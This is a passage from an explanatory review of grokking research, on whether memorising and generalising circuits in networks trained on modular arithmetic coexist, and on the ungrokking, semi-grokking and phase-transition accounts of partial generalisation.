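Whether the solution uses both circuits or only one depends on how much penalty a small increase in circuit weight adds. A circuit's penalty is proportional to P² × w^(2/k), so a small increase in w adds an amount proportional to P² × w^(2/k − 1). When k is below 2, this added penalty starts at zero and rises as the circuit grows. Putting a little weight on an unused circuit then adds almost no penalty, so the solution with the lowest total penalty uses both circuits and divides the weight so that a further small increase would add the same penalty for either. When k is above 2, the added penalty falls as a circuit grows, so the solution with the lowest total penalty puts all the weight on one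 circuit.

In the simulation, k = 1.2, so the exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3 and each circuit's weight is proportional to 1/P³, where P is its unit norm. A memorising circuit with twice the unit norm of the generalising one gets one eighth as much weight. Circuits with equal unit norms get equal weight.

As a check, the table gives the penalty P² × w^(2/k), summed over both circuits, for a total circuit weight of 9 and unit norms of 1 and 2.

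| Generalising weight | Memorising weight | Penalty at k = 1.2 | Penalty at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 13.6 |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |

The 8-to-1 division has a smaller penalty than the generalising circuit alone at k = 1.2, but nearly twice the penalty at k = 3. The strength of weight decay, α, multiplies every penalty in the table equally, so it does not affect which division has the smallest penalty. The theory therefore predicts that α will not change the critical dataset size.

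The theorem identifies the division of weight with the lowest loss but does not show that training will reach it. With k above 2, the first bit of weight on an unused circuit also adds the most to the loss. If a network relies entirely on memorisation, a small step towards the rule therefore increases the loss, even if a complete switch would reduce it. Varma and colleagues mention a similar possibility for training near the critical size, where the memorising circuit might always end up with all the weight because it forms first. The outcome might also depend on the random initial weights. Either way, each run would grok or fail to grok.

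Other theoretical work finds that deeper networks tend to concentrate their weight. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that, in a two-layer network, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty proportional to the size of each unit's output weights, once all units have input weights of the same size. Such penalties tend to produce sparse solutions, in which many units are inactive. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) analyses networks made of parallel L-layer subnetworks, where weight decay penalises the strength of each subnetwork with exponent 2/L, the same as the exponent 2/k in the two-circuit model. These subnetworks learn what they compute, so the result does not depend on fixed tables.

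### From a mixture of circuits to a middling score

Even when training keeps both circuits, the two-circuit model does not produce a middling accuracy. On every test input, the correct answer has a logit of w_G and its strongest competitor has a logit of w_M, so the network answers every test input correctly if w_G is larger and incorrectly if w_M is larger. With w_G = 8 and w_M = 1, for example, test accuracy is 100% although the memorising circuit is still active.

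The probabilities change more gradually than the accuracy. Suppose the total circuit weight is 9 and there are 113 possible answers. With a weight of 5 on the generalising circuit and 4 on the memorising one, the network gives the correct answer to each test input a probability of 47% and gets them all right. With the weights reversed, that probability is 17% and the network gets them all wrong. On training inputs, the probability of the correct answer is 98.6% in both cases. The model can therefore easily produce a middling test loss, but its test accuracy is always 0% or 100% unless the two weights are exactly equal.

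Middling accuracy requires the relative strength of the circuits to vary between inputs, so that the rule determines the answer to some unseen pairs and memorisation determines the answer to others. Varma and colleagues suggest something similar for their ungrokking experiments, in which final accuracy increases smoothly with dataset size. The generalising circuit may become the stronger of the two on more inputs as the dataset grows. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* includes this variation in its model. Each pattern in the model has a "generalisation set", the inputs that the network classifies with that pattern even if they were not in the training data. If several patterns each cover part of the test set, accuracy can take any value.

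For modular addition, the variation may come mainly from the memorising circuit. The exact trigonometric algorithm gives the correct answer the same logit for every pair, because all the cosines equal 1 for that answer. The memorising circuit has no regularity that would make its logits equally strong on every unseen pair.

The following calculation illustrates how much the result depends on a close match between the circuits. The amount of variation in it is an assumption, not a measurement. On each test input, let the ratio of generalising to memorising strength be w_G/w_M multiplied by a random factor. Let the natural logarithm of this factor follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the factor lies between 0.82 and 1.22 for about two thirds of the inputs. With k = 1.2, w_G/w_M is the cube of the norm ratio r = P_M/P_G. The network is right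 whenever the combined ratio is above 1, which gives

test accuracy = Φ(3 × ln r / 0.2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Norm ratio, memorising to generalising | Ratio of circuit weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 22% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1.05 | 1.16 | 77% |
| 1.10 | 1.33 | 92% |
| 1.20 | 1.73 | 99.7% |

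Accuracy would fall between 10% and 90% only if the two unit norms were within about 9% of each other. The 83% accuracy of the example run from the 200-run sweep would correspond to a norm ratio of about 1.07. Since the efficiency of both circuits varies with the seed, few runs would fall within such a narrow range by chance. More variation between inputs would widen this range. For example, with a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.2, accuracy at a norm ratio of 1.20 would be 91% instead of 99.7%.

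The range also narrows as k approaches 2, because the same difference in norm then leads to a larger difference in circuit weight. The next table keeps the standard deviation at 0.2.

| k | Weight of a memorising circuit with twice the norm, relative to the generalising one | Norm ratio at which accuracy reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1/4 | 1.14 |
| 1.2 | 1/8 | 1.09 |
| 1.5 | 1/64 | 1.04 |
| 1.8 | 1/262,144 | 1.01 |

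### Which case applies to a transformer?

If k is read literally as depth, a transformer falls under the case where the most efficient circuit takes all the weight. This is an inference from the theorem, not a claim Varma and colleagues make. It creates a problem for the explanation, because the networks that showed semi-grokking were transformers.

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) works out how a transformer's outputs change when all its weights are multiplied by a number c. Each linear layer adds one power of c. Layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals to a standard size, cancels any scaling before it. For a standard transformer encoder without constant terms, followed by a linear layer that produces the logits, the paper finds that the outputs grow approximately as c². This makes k about 2,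 which is the boundary value.

The networks in modular-addition experiments may be further from the sharing case. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation, so nothing cancels the scaling of its earlier layers. Every path from the input to the logits passes through at least the first and last layers of weights, so it scales with c to a power of at least 2. The paths that combine a and b also pass through the layers in between, so no single value of k describes the network exactly. The simulation used a lower value, k = 1.2, which would correspond to a network with between one and two layers.

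One possible solution is to relax the theorem's assumption that both circuits produce identical logits on every training example. If their strengths vary between examples, a mixture can fit the data better than either circuit alone. Suppose two equally efficient circuits each have logits 20% above average on half of the training examples and 20% below average on the other half, and each is strong where the other is weak. With a total circuit weight of 9 and 113 answers, either circuit alone gives a cross-entropy of 0.041, while an equal mixture gives 0.014 because the differences cancel out. At k = 2, the weight decay penalty is the same in both cases, so the mixture has the lower total loss. Variation between inputs, which a middling score requires anyway, could therefore also cause training to keep both circuits. For k above 2, a mixture has a larger weight decay penalty, so it has the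 lower total loss only if its better fit outweighs the increase.

The model also adds up the circuits' squared norms as if the circuits shared no weights. Real circuits may share some, which would change the total. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only weight norm, not other constraints such as interference between circuits and limited room in the network's internal signals.

They write that semi-grokking is "not strictly implied by our theory", but elsewhere in the paper they list it among their confirmed predictions. Later summaries have repeated this stronger description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes both ungrokking and semi-grokking as confirmed predictions of the account.

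This is fair for ungrokking, because a network that kept its generalising circuit after long training on a dataset far below the critical size would have counted against the theory. The absence of semi-grokking would not have counted against it, because if every run in the sweep had either grokked or failed, Varma and colleagues could have concluded that training selects a single circuit. The middling runs are therefore weaker evidence for the efficiency explanation than a confirmed prediction would normally be.

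## How well does the efficiency explanation stand up to tests?

The efficiency explanation has passed its most direct tests on modular addition. Networks need larger weights to memorise more examples but not to apply the rule to more examples, and networks that have grokked lose the rule when training continues on too little data. The explanation is less successful at predicting the dataset sizes at which partial generalisation occurs, because these depend on a network's initial weights.

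### Measuring efficiency

To compare the two circuits, Varma and colleagues needed networks that each contained only one of them. For the memorising circuit, they trained networks on completely random answers and assumed that the whole weight norm was used to store them. For the generalising circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the wave patterns of the trigonometric algorithm.

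The researchers varied the seed, the dataset size and the strength of weight decay, and recorded the correct answer's logit and the weight norm for each run. They then sorted the runs into six bands by logit and looked at how the norm changed with dataset size within each band. As the efficiency explanation predicts, the norm of the memorising networks rose with dataset size, while the norm of the generalising networks stayed the same.

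Varma and colleagues also used these measurements to estimate the critical dataset size. Rohin Shah, one of the two lead authors, wrote in answers to the software company Arize AI that the generalising networks usually had norms between 27 and 33. Memorising networks reached the same norms with 500 to 1,000 examples (4–8% of the table), so the critical size should be roughly in that range.

The results varied widely between seeds. In a plot of all the generalising networks, those with larger norms do not seem to have larger logits, which would contradict the explanation. The expected relation appears only between runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay. The memorising networks varied even more, and the most efficient of them needed less norm than the generalising ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which version of a circuit training finds.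 In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma said that versions of the rule can differ in which key frequencies they use, how many, and how strongly, but he was not sure that this accounts for the variation.

Neither type of network perfectly represents a circuit inside an ordinary network. A network can store fewer answers for real sums because (a, b) and (b, a) have the same answer, and random answers lack this symmetry. The saving is small near the critical size. In a random training set of 1,000 pairs, only about 8% have their mirror image in the set, so the symmetry reduces the number of separate answers by about 4%. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the generalising networks were trained on large datasets. The rule plausibly needs the same norm near the critical size, since the algorithm does not depend on the number of examples, but this is an extrapolation.

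The measurements also seemed to contradict the power law between norm and logits that the two-circuit model assumes, although an unnoticed confounding factor may explain this. The prediction about dataset size does not depend on the power law, because it only requires comparing norms at equal logits. But if real circuits do not follow the power law, the exponent k cannot determine whether training keeps one circuit or both.

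*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers independent theoretical support. It proves that, early in training, a broad class of models cannot do well on modular addition without training on a fixed share of all possible pairs. Later in training, a two-layer network can generalise from far fewer pairs if it fits its training data perfectly and its largest weight stays below a bound. This fits the idea that limiting the size of the weights favours the rule. However, the proof concerns the largest single weight rather than the overall norm, and it does not cover mixtures of circuits.

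### Ungrokking

Ungrokking is a more demanding test. If a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it should gradually replace the rule with memorised answers. Varma and colleagues predicted this before they looked for it.

They first trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on a small subset. One set of 70 runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, each about 25% larger than the last, with ten seeds per size. Every run began at 100% test accuracy. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to a poor level while training accuracy stayed at 100%. At intermediate sizes, test accuracy settled at a middling level.

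Runs that ended near 70% had 800 to 1,000 examples, within Shah's range for the critical size. Varma agreed in the AXRP interview that the theory alone does not determine where the threshold should be. The match still supports the theory, because the norm measurements came from separate networks, but a match is easy to get when the top of the range is twice the bottom.

In another sweep, Varma and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay. The curves of final accuracy against subset size overlapped almost perfectly, as the explanation predicts. Varma also recalls that ungrokking took longer with weaker weight decay, which would make sense if weight decay drives the change, but that result is not in the paper.

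Reviewers asked how ungrokking differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning from new data. In an example of catastrophic forgetting from *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) took a network that had grokked a modular task with p = 113 and continued training it with p = 107. Its accuracy on the first task dropped at once. The new data had different correct answers. In ungrokking, every remaining example comes from the old training set, and the rule the network learned still answers all of them correctly. Something other than conflicting data must therefore cause the network to lose the rule, such as a more efficient way to fit the same examples.

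Varma argued in the interview that ungrokking also counts against two rival explanations of grokking. The first is that a network generalises once it finds a good internal representation of the numbers. But a grokked network already has that representation, so reducing the data should not remove it. The second is that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the data until it finds the rule. This does not explain why a network that has already found the rule loses it below a certain dataset size.

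Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks in modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations. After 100,000 further steps on a reduced dataset, test accuracy had fallen on many of the tasks, often to nearly zero. For most tasks, the threshold again did not depend on weight decay. In some of the exceptions, the networks may have needed more than 100,000 steps to settle.

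### Why ungrokking is the best evidence for a lasting mixture

An ungrokking network starts with the complete rule, so unfinished learning cannot explain its errors, as it might for a network that climbs to 70% from random weights. Individual runs converged to intermediate accuracies, whereas every run would end near 100% or near zero if training always strengthened one circuit and removed the other. Final accuracy rose smoothly with the number of examples, though the same rise looks like a sharp threshold over a wider range of dataset sizes.

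The training loss also supports the efficiency explanation. Varma and colleagues found that, at each dataset size, networks that started from grokked weights converged to a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. The mixtures are therefore not just poor solutions in which training got stuck.

To estimate the balance between the circuits, Varma and colleagues also split each network's logits into a trigonometric part and a remainder, which they treated as the memorising circuit's output. They then divided the trigonometric part's logit for the correct answer by the remainder's. Among networks with similar weight norms, this ratio rose steadily with dataset size, by six orders of magnitude in total. Theorem D.4 predicts a change in this direction for networks that keep both circuits.

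The size of the change is harder to explain. At k = 1.2, the value used in the simulation, the ratio of circuit weights is the cube of the norm ratio, so a millionfold change would require the norm ratio to change a hundredfold. The number of examples changed less than fourfold. If k were close to 2, a much smaller change in the norm ratio would be enough. The ratio of circuit weights may also exaggerate the shift, because the method tends to underestimate memorisation.

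The first phase of training used the whole table, so the network had already seen every pair later used for testing, and leftover memorised answers could raise its test score. The effect is probably small, because the starting networks contained almost nothing except the trigonometric circuit, and weight decay should erase memorised answers that no longer reduce the loss.

These experiments show that a mixture can last, but not that training from random weights will produce one. Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a quicker way to find the same final states, so they take the results on other tasks as some support for semi-grokking on those tasks. This argument works only if ungrokking and training from random weights lead to similar final states, and their results on modular addition give reason to doubt that they do.

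### The threshold depends on the starting point

One network trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples. Networks that started from a grokked state reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the outcome depended only on the efficiency of two fixed circuits, the starting weights would not matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

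Their interpretation still relies on efficiency. A network trained first on the whole table may learn a more efficient version of the rule than one trained on only 2,000 examples, and that version can then compete with memorisation on a smaller dataset.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another mechanism that could produce the same gap. It draws on hysteresis, the physics term for a system's state depending on its history. A network can stay in a low-accuracy state even though a better one exists, because every path to the better one first increases the loss. It escapes when random noise in training pushes it over this barrier. If the same applies in reverse, a grokked network would keep the rule somewhat below the balance point and a memorising network would keep memorising somewhat above it, so the balance point would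 lie between the two thresholds.

The gap is in the expected direction, but the proposed noise comes from training on small random batches. The DeepMind networks used the whole training set at every step, so something else would have to disturb them for them to escape. The norm measurements also put the balance point at 500 to 1,000 examples, which is close to the threshold for grokked networks rather than midway between the two thresholds.

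A third account does not rely on efficiency. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) describes training as movement through a network of possible solutions. Removing data removes connections between them, until no path leads from memorisation to the rule. In this account, the time to grok is proportional to 1/(D − D_c), where D is the number of examples and D_c the critical number, so it grows without limit as D approaches D_c. This could explain why random starts fail on small datasets, but not why a network that already has the rule would abandon it. Ungrokking therefore suggests that efficiency affects which solution is better, while the available paths may determine whether training reaches it. The lower training loss after a grokked start is consistent with this combination.

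### Flaws in the measure of circuit strength

Because nobody knows how the memorising circuit works, Varma and colleagues could only define its output as whatever the trigonometric part doesn't account for. Any third mechanism, such as a partly wrong rule, would therefore count as memorisation. This is a serious weakness for studying partial generalisation, because a partly wrong rule is one of the possible explanations for it other than a mixture of circuits.

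The split also overestimates the generalising circuit and underestimates the memorising one. On training pairs, both circuits give the correct answer a high logit, so the trigonometric part absorbs some of the memorised output. In semi-grokking networks, the remainder even gave correct training answers large negative logits, although a circuit that stores those answers should give them high logits.

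Another problem is that the measure uses only the correct answer's logit, although the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. In one ordinary grokking run, the memorising logit was close to zero after epoch 4,000, but the test loss kept falling. Varma and colleagues think training was still removing wrong answers that the memorising circuit gave on test pairs, which their measure cannot detect.

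The circuits may not be separable. Varma said on the AXRP podcast that the theory's model of independent circuits is "completely unrealistic". The weights that make up most of the norm while a network memorises overlap heavily with those that do so after it generalises, far more than chance would produce. He defended the model because it still makes good predictions, but said it breaks down at intermediate accuracies, which it cannot produce.

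*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, which compares the speeds of memorising and generalising, has a similar difficulty, because the time it records for generalising may include some memorising. Its results support the condition that the rule must form more slowly than memorisation. Formulas fitted to tasks with p up to 139 predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently above p ≈ 168, and at p = 197 and 199 no tested model size showed a delay in all ten seeds. Comparing speeds can predict whether generalisation comes late, but it doesn't explain why generalisation would stop halfway.

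Shah told Arize AI that a bug in the plotting code had likely caused the spikes in the test accuracy of the 83% run, so they are probably not evidence against the efficiency explanation. He had no firm explanation for the fluctuating training loss, but suggested that noise might make training switch between circuits of similar efficiency.

### Objections from later experiments

Several experiments that start training from random weights appear to contradict the claim that the critical dataset size does not depend on weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of several weight decay strengths on a task with p = 97.

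| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that grokked, out of 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Average steps to grok | – | 12,700 | 4,900 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 43,667 | – |

Between 0.1 and 1.0, weight decay changed only the time to grok, which is consistent with the efficiency explanation. The runs at 0.01 may have failed because they were too short. Under the paper's law, the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay, so grokking at 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps. The runs at 5.0 apparently failed because the networks never fitted their training data. Ootani found the same pattern in single-digit addition modulo 10, where 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. The claim about the critical size therefore holds at most for weight decay that still lets a network fit its data. Testing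 the claim from random weights takes very long runs, but ungrokking is faster because it starts with a network that has already learned the rule.

Singh and colleagues challenge the explanation more directly. They used distillation, training a student network to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked. The student trained on 20% of the pairs for p = 107 and generalised even without weight decay and while its norm grew. Without distillation, the network did not generalise within 30,000 steps. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential, and that distillation makes grokking possible below the critical dataset size.

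But 20% of that table is about 2,290 examples. Many DeepMind runs generalised with 1,500 to 2,050 examples from a slightly larger table, though some took millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues probably used too few examples for grokking to happen within 30,000 steps, which is a different threshold from the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The teacher's probabilities also contain information that the bare answers lack, so the student had a different problem to solve. Generalisation without weight decay is still a gap in the explanation, as Varma and colleagues accept. They suspect that gradient descent itself is similarly biased towards the rule.

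In the distillation experiments, a larger network that learned from two teachers also stopped short of 100% accuracy, without any obvious competition between circuits. One of the teachers had trained on only 25% of its pairs, and Singh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to this imperfect teacher.

Networks can also lose the rule when their dataset stays the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), this happened after about ten million steps without weight decay. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in transformers and how it varies with weight decay. A loss of generalisation therefore does not prove that efficiency has changed. The ungrokking results are more specific, because the outcome depended on the number of examples and hardly at all on the strength of weight decay. In 2024, Varma predicted that ungrokking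 would also occur without weight decay if some other pressure favoured the more efficient circuit, but he left this for others to test.

The hardest objection to answer is that the direction of causation is unclear. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) asks whether a smaller norm leads a network to the rule, or whether finding the rule allows the norm to shrink. The efficiency measurements show only that the two are correlated. Ungrokking experiments give stronger evidence because they change the dataset, but removing examples also gives the network less information about the rule. No published experiment appears to change the efficiency of one circuit while holding everything else fixed.

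Researchers could use the natural variation between seeds to test the efficiency explanation more directly. They could measure the norm that each grokked network needs to produce a given logit, then shrink its dataset until the network loses the rule. If efficiency is the cause, networks with a less efficient version of the rule should lose it at larger dataset sizes. On the podcast AXRP, Varma suggested another test. If k is small enough, some memorisation should remain even on large datasets and leave a small gap between training and test performance. He said that this gap exists and that the measured efficiencies should predict its size for any number of examples.

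## Is a middling score where training ends, or a long pause?

Some middling scores are only pauses. In the 200-run sweep, many networks stayed at a middling test accuracy for millions of epochs, some through several plateaus, before generalising fully, a pattern called transient semi-grokking. It is unclear whether a middling score reached from random weights is ever permanent, because a network still at 60% when training stops might have improved with more training.

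### A plateau of ten million epochs

Varma and colleagues examined one transient run, which they describe as cherry-picked. The network trained on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the table. Every step used all of them, so an epoch here is one weight update.

| Epoch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 million | Test accuracy rose to about 55% |
| 8 to 18 million | Test accuracy stayed there |
| 18 million | The weight norm dropped suddenly and test accuracy rose to 100% |
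| 32 million | Test loss rose, for unknown reasons |

This run would have counted as a failure to generalise if training had stopped after 5 million epochs, as semi-grokking after 15 million, and as ordinary grokking after 20 million.

Varma and colleagues suspect that a network can learn several versions of the generalising circuit, and that the more efficient versions take longer to learn. The network would first learn a version about as efficient as memorisation at this dataset size, which gives a middling score. Ten million epochs later, a more efficient version would form and take over. The sudden drop in weight norm fits this guess, but they plotted only accuracy, loss and norm for this run, so the evidence for a new circuit is indirect.

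A modest gain in efficiency would be enough. In the earlier illustrative calculation with k = 1.2, an accuracy of 55% corresponds to a norm ratio of about 1.01. A new generalising circuit that needs 16% less norm would increase the ratio to 1.20 and the accuracy to 99.7%. The norms of the purely generalising networks vary by about that much, although some of this variation may come from differences in weight decay.

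The two-circuit model also suggests that such a plateau can end only if something new forms. With two fixed circuits and k below 2, the total loss has only one minimum, a mixture, and training would stay there permanently. With k above 2, every minimum contains a single circuit, so training should not stay at a mixture for long. In this model, a mixture that lasts ten million epochs and then disappears means that the circuits have changed.

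Varma and colleagues guess that, with longer training, many of the semi-grokked runs would have grokked fully and many of the runs that had not generalised at all would have generalised at least partly. If they are right, the figure of at least six in 200 is the number of networks that happened to be on a plateau when training stopped. Longer training would not necessarily lower that number, because new runs would reach a plateau as others left.

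### What the training loss shows

Networks that started from grokked weights reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so the randomly started networks had not found the best solution available. This is a reason to doubt that their final accuracy is the natural balance between memorisation and the rule.

The comparison between grokked and random starting weights does not show that semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more time. It covered 390 to 1,494 examples, while the semi-grokking sweep began at 1,500. The ungrokking runs also showed that the better solution can itself generalise only partially. Training may never reach the better solution from a random start. Varma and colleagues used grokked starting weights because networks are hard to train to convergence on so little data, so some of the runs from random weights may have been unfinished.

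One network that stopped halfway, with about 2,000 examples, reached only 70% accuracy. Grokked networks keep that accuracy with half as many examples, so they would presumably keep a higher one with 2,000. The 70% network was therefore probably not at the best mixture for its dataset. It may have been on the way to a better one, or unable to reach it.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) suggest in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that training might miss the better solution because it occupies a small volume of weight space, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with a large volume. They took networks trained on large datasets and measured the volume around each solution when only a small part of the data counted towards the loss. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could go before this loss passed a threshold. In image classification, the solutions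 from large datasets also fitted the small datasets and generalised far better than the solutions found by training on the small datasets, but they occupied much less volume.

Their results for arithmetic modulo 97 are less clear. With larger datasets, training sometimes found the smaller solution, and the differences were about as large as the variation between seeds. Fan and colleagues also followed a small network as it grokked. Between epochs 500 and 5,000 its training loss hardly changed, but the volume of its solution shrank steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. So a network can keep changing while its accuracy stays the same. But that plateau came before the network generalised, and nobody appears to have made the same measurement during a pause at middling accuracy.

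### Grokking as a first-order phase transition

Several researchers have compared a network on a plateau to a material about to change state. A phase transition is an abrupt change in a large system as some condition, such as temperature or volume, changes gradually. In a first-order transition, such as vapour condensing into water, the two states are clearly different and equally favourable at the transition, so they can exist side by side. Compressing vapour first produces droplets, and this mixed phase lasts until all the vapour has condensed.

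Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, apply the idea to individual neurons. Before the transition, the weights of every neuron fluctuate around a state unrelated to the rule. In the mixed phase, some neurons have specialised in a feature of the rule, like droplets in the vapour. Later, all of them have. One of their tasks was to learn a function with an easy linear part and a harder cubic part. With the other settings fixed, the transition on this task occurs at a critical value of

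n² / (σ⁴ × N),

where n is the number of examples, σ² the strength of the noise in training and N the number of neurons. Doubling the number of examples has the same effect as halving σ² or using a quarter of the neurons. Larger networks therefore need more data here, whereas Huang and colleagues found that larger transformers need less, so the formula does not carry over directly to the networks that showed semi-grokking.

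The mixed phase is a stable state in which learning is incomplete, so it looks like a candidate for semi-grokking. But the theory describes networks already at equilibrium and does not predict how long they take to reach it. Incomplete learning in this sense also does not produce a middling accuracy. In a calculation for addition modulo 401, with the whole table as training data, the error shrinks by about 30% over the mixed phase. The networks' average output is then a weaker copy of the correct output. In that average, the right answer still has the highest score for every pair, although a single network may deviate from it.

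Rubin and colleagues observed delayed generalisation in a separate experiment on the cubic task, where they trained 50 networks on 600 examples for seven million epochs. They measured loss, not accuracy, and mention semi-grokking only when describing earlier work.

Other researchers dispute the comparison with a first-order transition. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reports the objection that grokking involves no entropy barrier, meaning that the network does not have to pass through a region with very few suitable weight settings. Zhang and colleagues, as summarised in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), compare grokking to the slow settling of glass. They found that generalising solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than memorising ones, yet training stays among the memorising ones for a long time. On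 this account, a middling score would be a slow stage on the way to full generalisation. That may not hold near the critical dataset size, because generalising solutions might no longer outnumber memorising ones when data is scarce.

### Escape from a metastable state

A metastable state survives small disturbances even though a better state exists. For example, water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a large enough disturbance makes it freeze.

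*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* examines such states in a three-layer linear network with only 170 parameters and two features to learn. The barrier comes from weight decay. In a network with three or more layers, the first small increase in a feature's strength adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so the total loss has to rise before it can fall. The same happens in the two-circuit model with k above 2.

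From ordinary random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When the researchers deliberately trapped it in a state with one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. From a state with neither feature, it took over 7,000 epochs to learn one, then paused again before learning the other, taking more than 10,000 in total. The paper predicts up to one such plateau per feature, which would produce a series like those in some of the DeepMind runs.

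The wait follows a law from chemistry:

wait = τ₀ × exp(barrier / temperature),

where τ₀ is a constant and the temperature stands for the noise that comes from training on small random batches. It is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If the exponential factor is 100 at one batch size, it is 10,000 at twice that size. Waiting times at five learning rates fitted the law closely (R² = 0.991), but the experiment did not vary the batch size.

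| | First-order transition | Noise-driven escape |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the plateau | No prediction | Grows exponentially with the barrier divided by the noise |
| More noise | Makes the feature harder to learn | Shortens the plateau |
| More training data | Favours the feature | Not varied systematically |
| Incomplete learning | Only some neurons have specialised | The network has learned only some features |
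| Measure of success | Error | Error |

The two predictions about noise are compatible, because noise could speed up an escape and still make the final state worse.

Neither account explains the ten-million-epoch plateau in the DeepMind run, which had no batch noise. Rounding errors or instability in the optimiser could have disturbed the network instead, but there is no evidence that they did. The linear network escaped quickly when it started from random weights, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training leads into such a trap. Both papers deal with incomplete learning, but not with middling test accuracy.

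*A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) proposes a related explanation that doesn't require a barrier. In this account, memorising solutions form a shell around a compact core of generalising ones. Small gradients and random fluctuations move the network slowly through the shell until it reaches the core, where it stays. The theory includes no obvious state in which the network would remain at a middling score.

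*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also treats grokking as escape from a metastable state. While a network memorises, the loss becomes more sharply curved in directions in which training barely moves the weights, and generalisation follows once the curvature reaches a critical level. If the same happens at middling accuracy, rising curvature might be a sign that the plateau is a pause and is about to end.

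### How the training budget affects the critical size

The wait for generalisation grows steeply as the training set shrinks, so the smallest dataset on which networks grok depends on how long researchers train them. At the rate that Power and colleagues measured on a permutation task, training for ten times as many steps would lower this apparent minimum by only about six percentage points.

There may also be a dataset size below which no amount of training helps. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network that has to recover a hidden direction from data with 5,000 input dimensions. Theory predicts a threshold of about 6 examples per dimension for this task. With 5 examples per dimension, the network learned nothing about the direction throughout training. Above the threshold, learning took longer the closer the dataset was to it. With 15 examples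 per dimension, the network learned the direction after a delay, and with 50 it learned quickly, with almost no gap between training and test performance.

The table compares two hypothetical tasks on which networks trained on 25% of the data grok in 10,000 steps. In the first, there is no threshold, and the wait before grokking grows by 45% for each percentage point of data removed. In the second, there is a true threshold at 10%, and the wait is inversely proportional to the distance from it, as *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* proposes.

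| Training budget in steps | Smallest share that groks, no threshold | Smallest share that groks, threshold at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 100,000 | 18.8% | 11.5% |
| 1 million | 12.6% | 10.2% |
| 10 million | 6.4% | 10.0% |

A single budget cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to increase it several times and check whether the apparent critical size stops falling.

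On modular addition, a short training run can make a training set look too small for the network to generalise. The network that Zhu and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs reached 100% after about 3,500 steps, while the DeepMind network with 1,532 pairs took 18 million. The set-ups differ, but anyone who stopped after 100,000 steps would have concluded that 1,532 pairs was below the critical size. Similarly, the networks that failed to grok at 20% of the data within 30,000 steps might have done so with more training, and the critical sizes that Huang and colleagues read from their accuracy curves might be too high.

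Varying the length of training would also help to show whether middling scores are pauses or the result of a lasting balance between circuits. If they are pauses, the range of dataset sizes that produces them should move towards smaller datasets as training gets longer, whereas a lasting balance should leave the range unchanged.

### When has a run converged?

Measurements taken when test accuracy jumps can be far from their final values. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of a network's embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its internal representation of the numbers varies. In small networks trained on addition modulo 59, the effective rank was three to five times higher when test accuracy passed 90% than at the end of training. It took a median of 18,000 more steps to settle, about as long as grokking had taken. In transformers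 trained to convergence, it was only 1.3 to 1.5 times higher at the jump than at the end.

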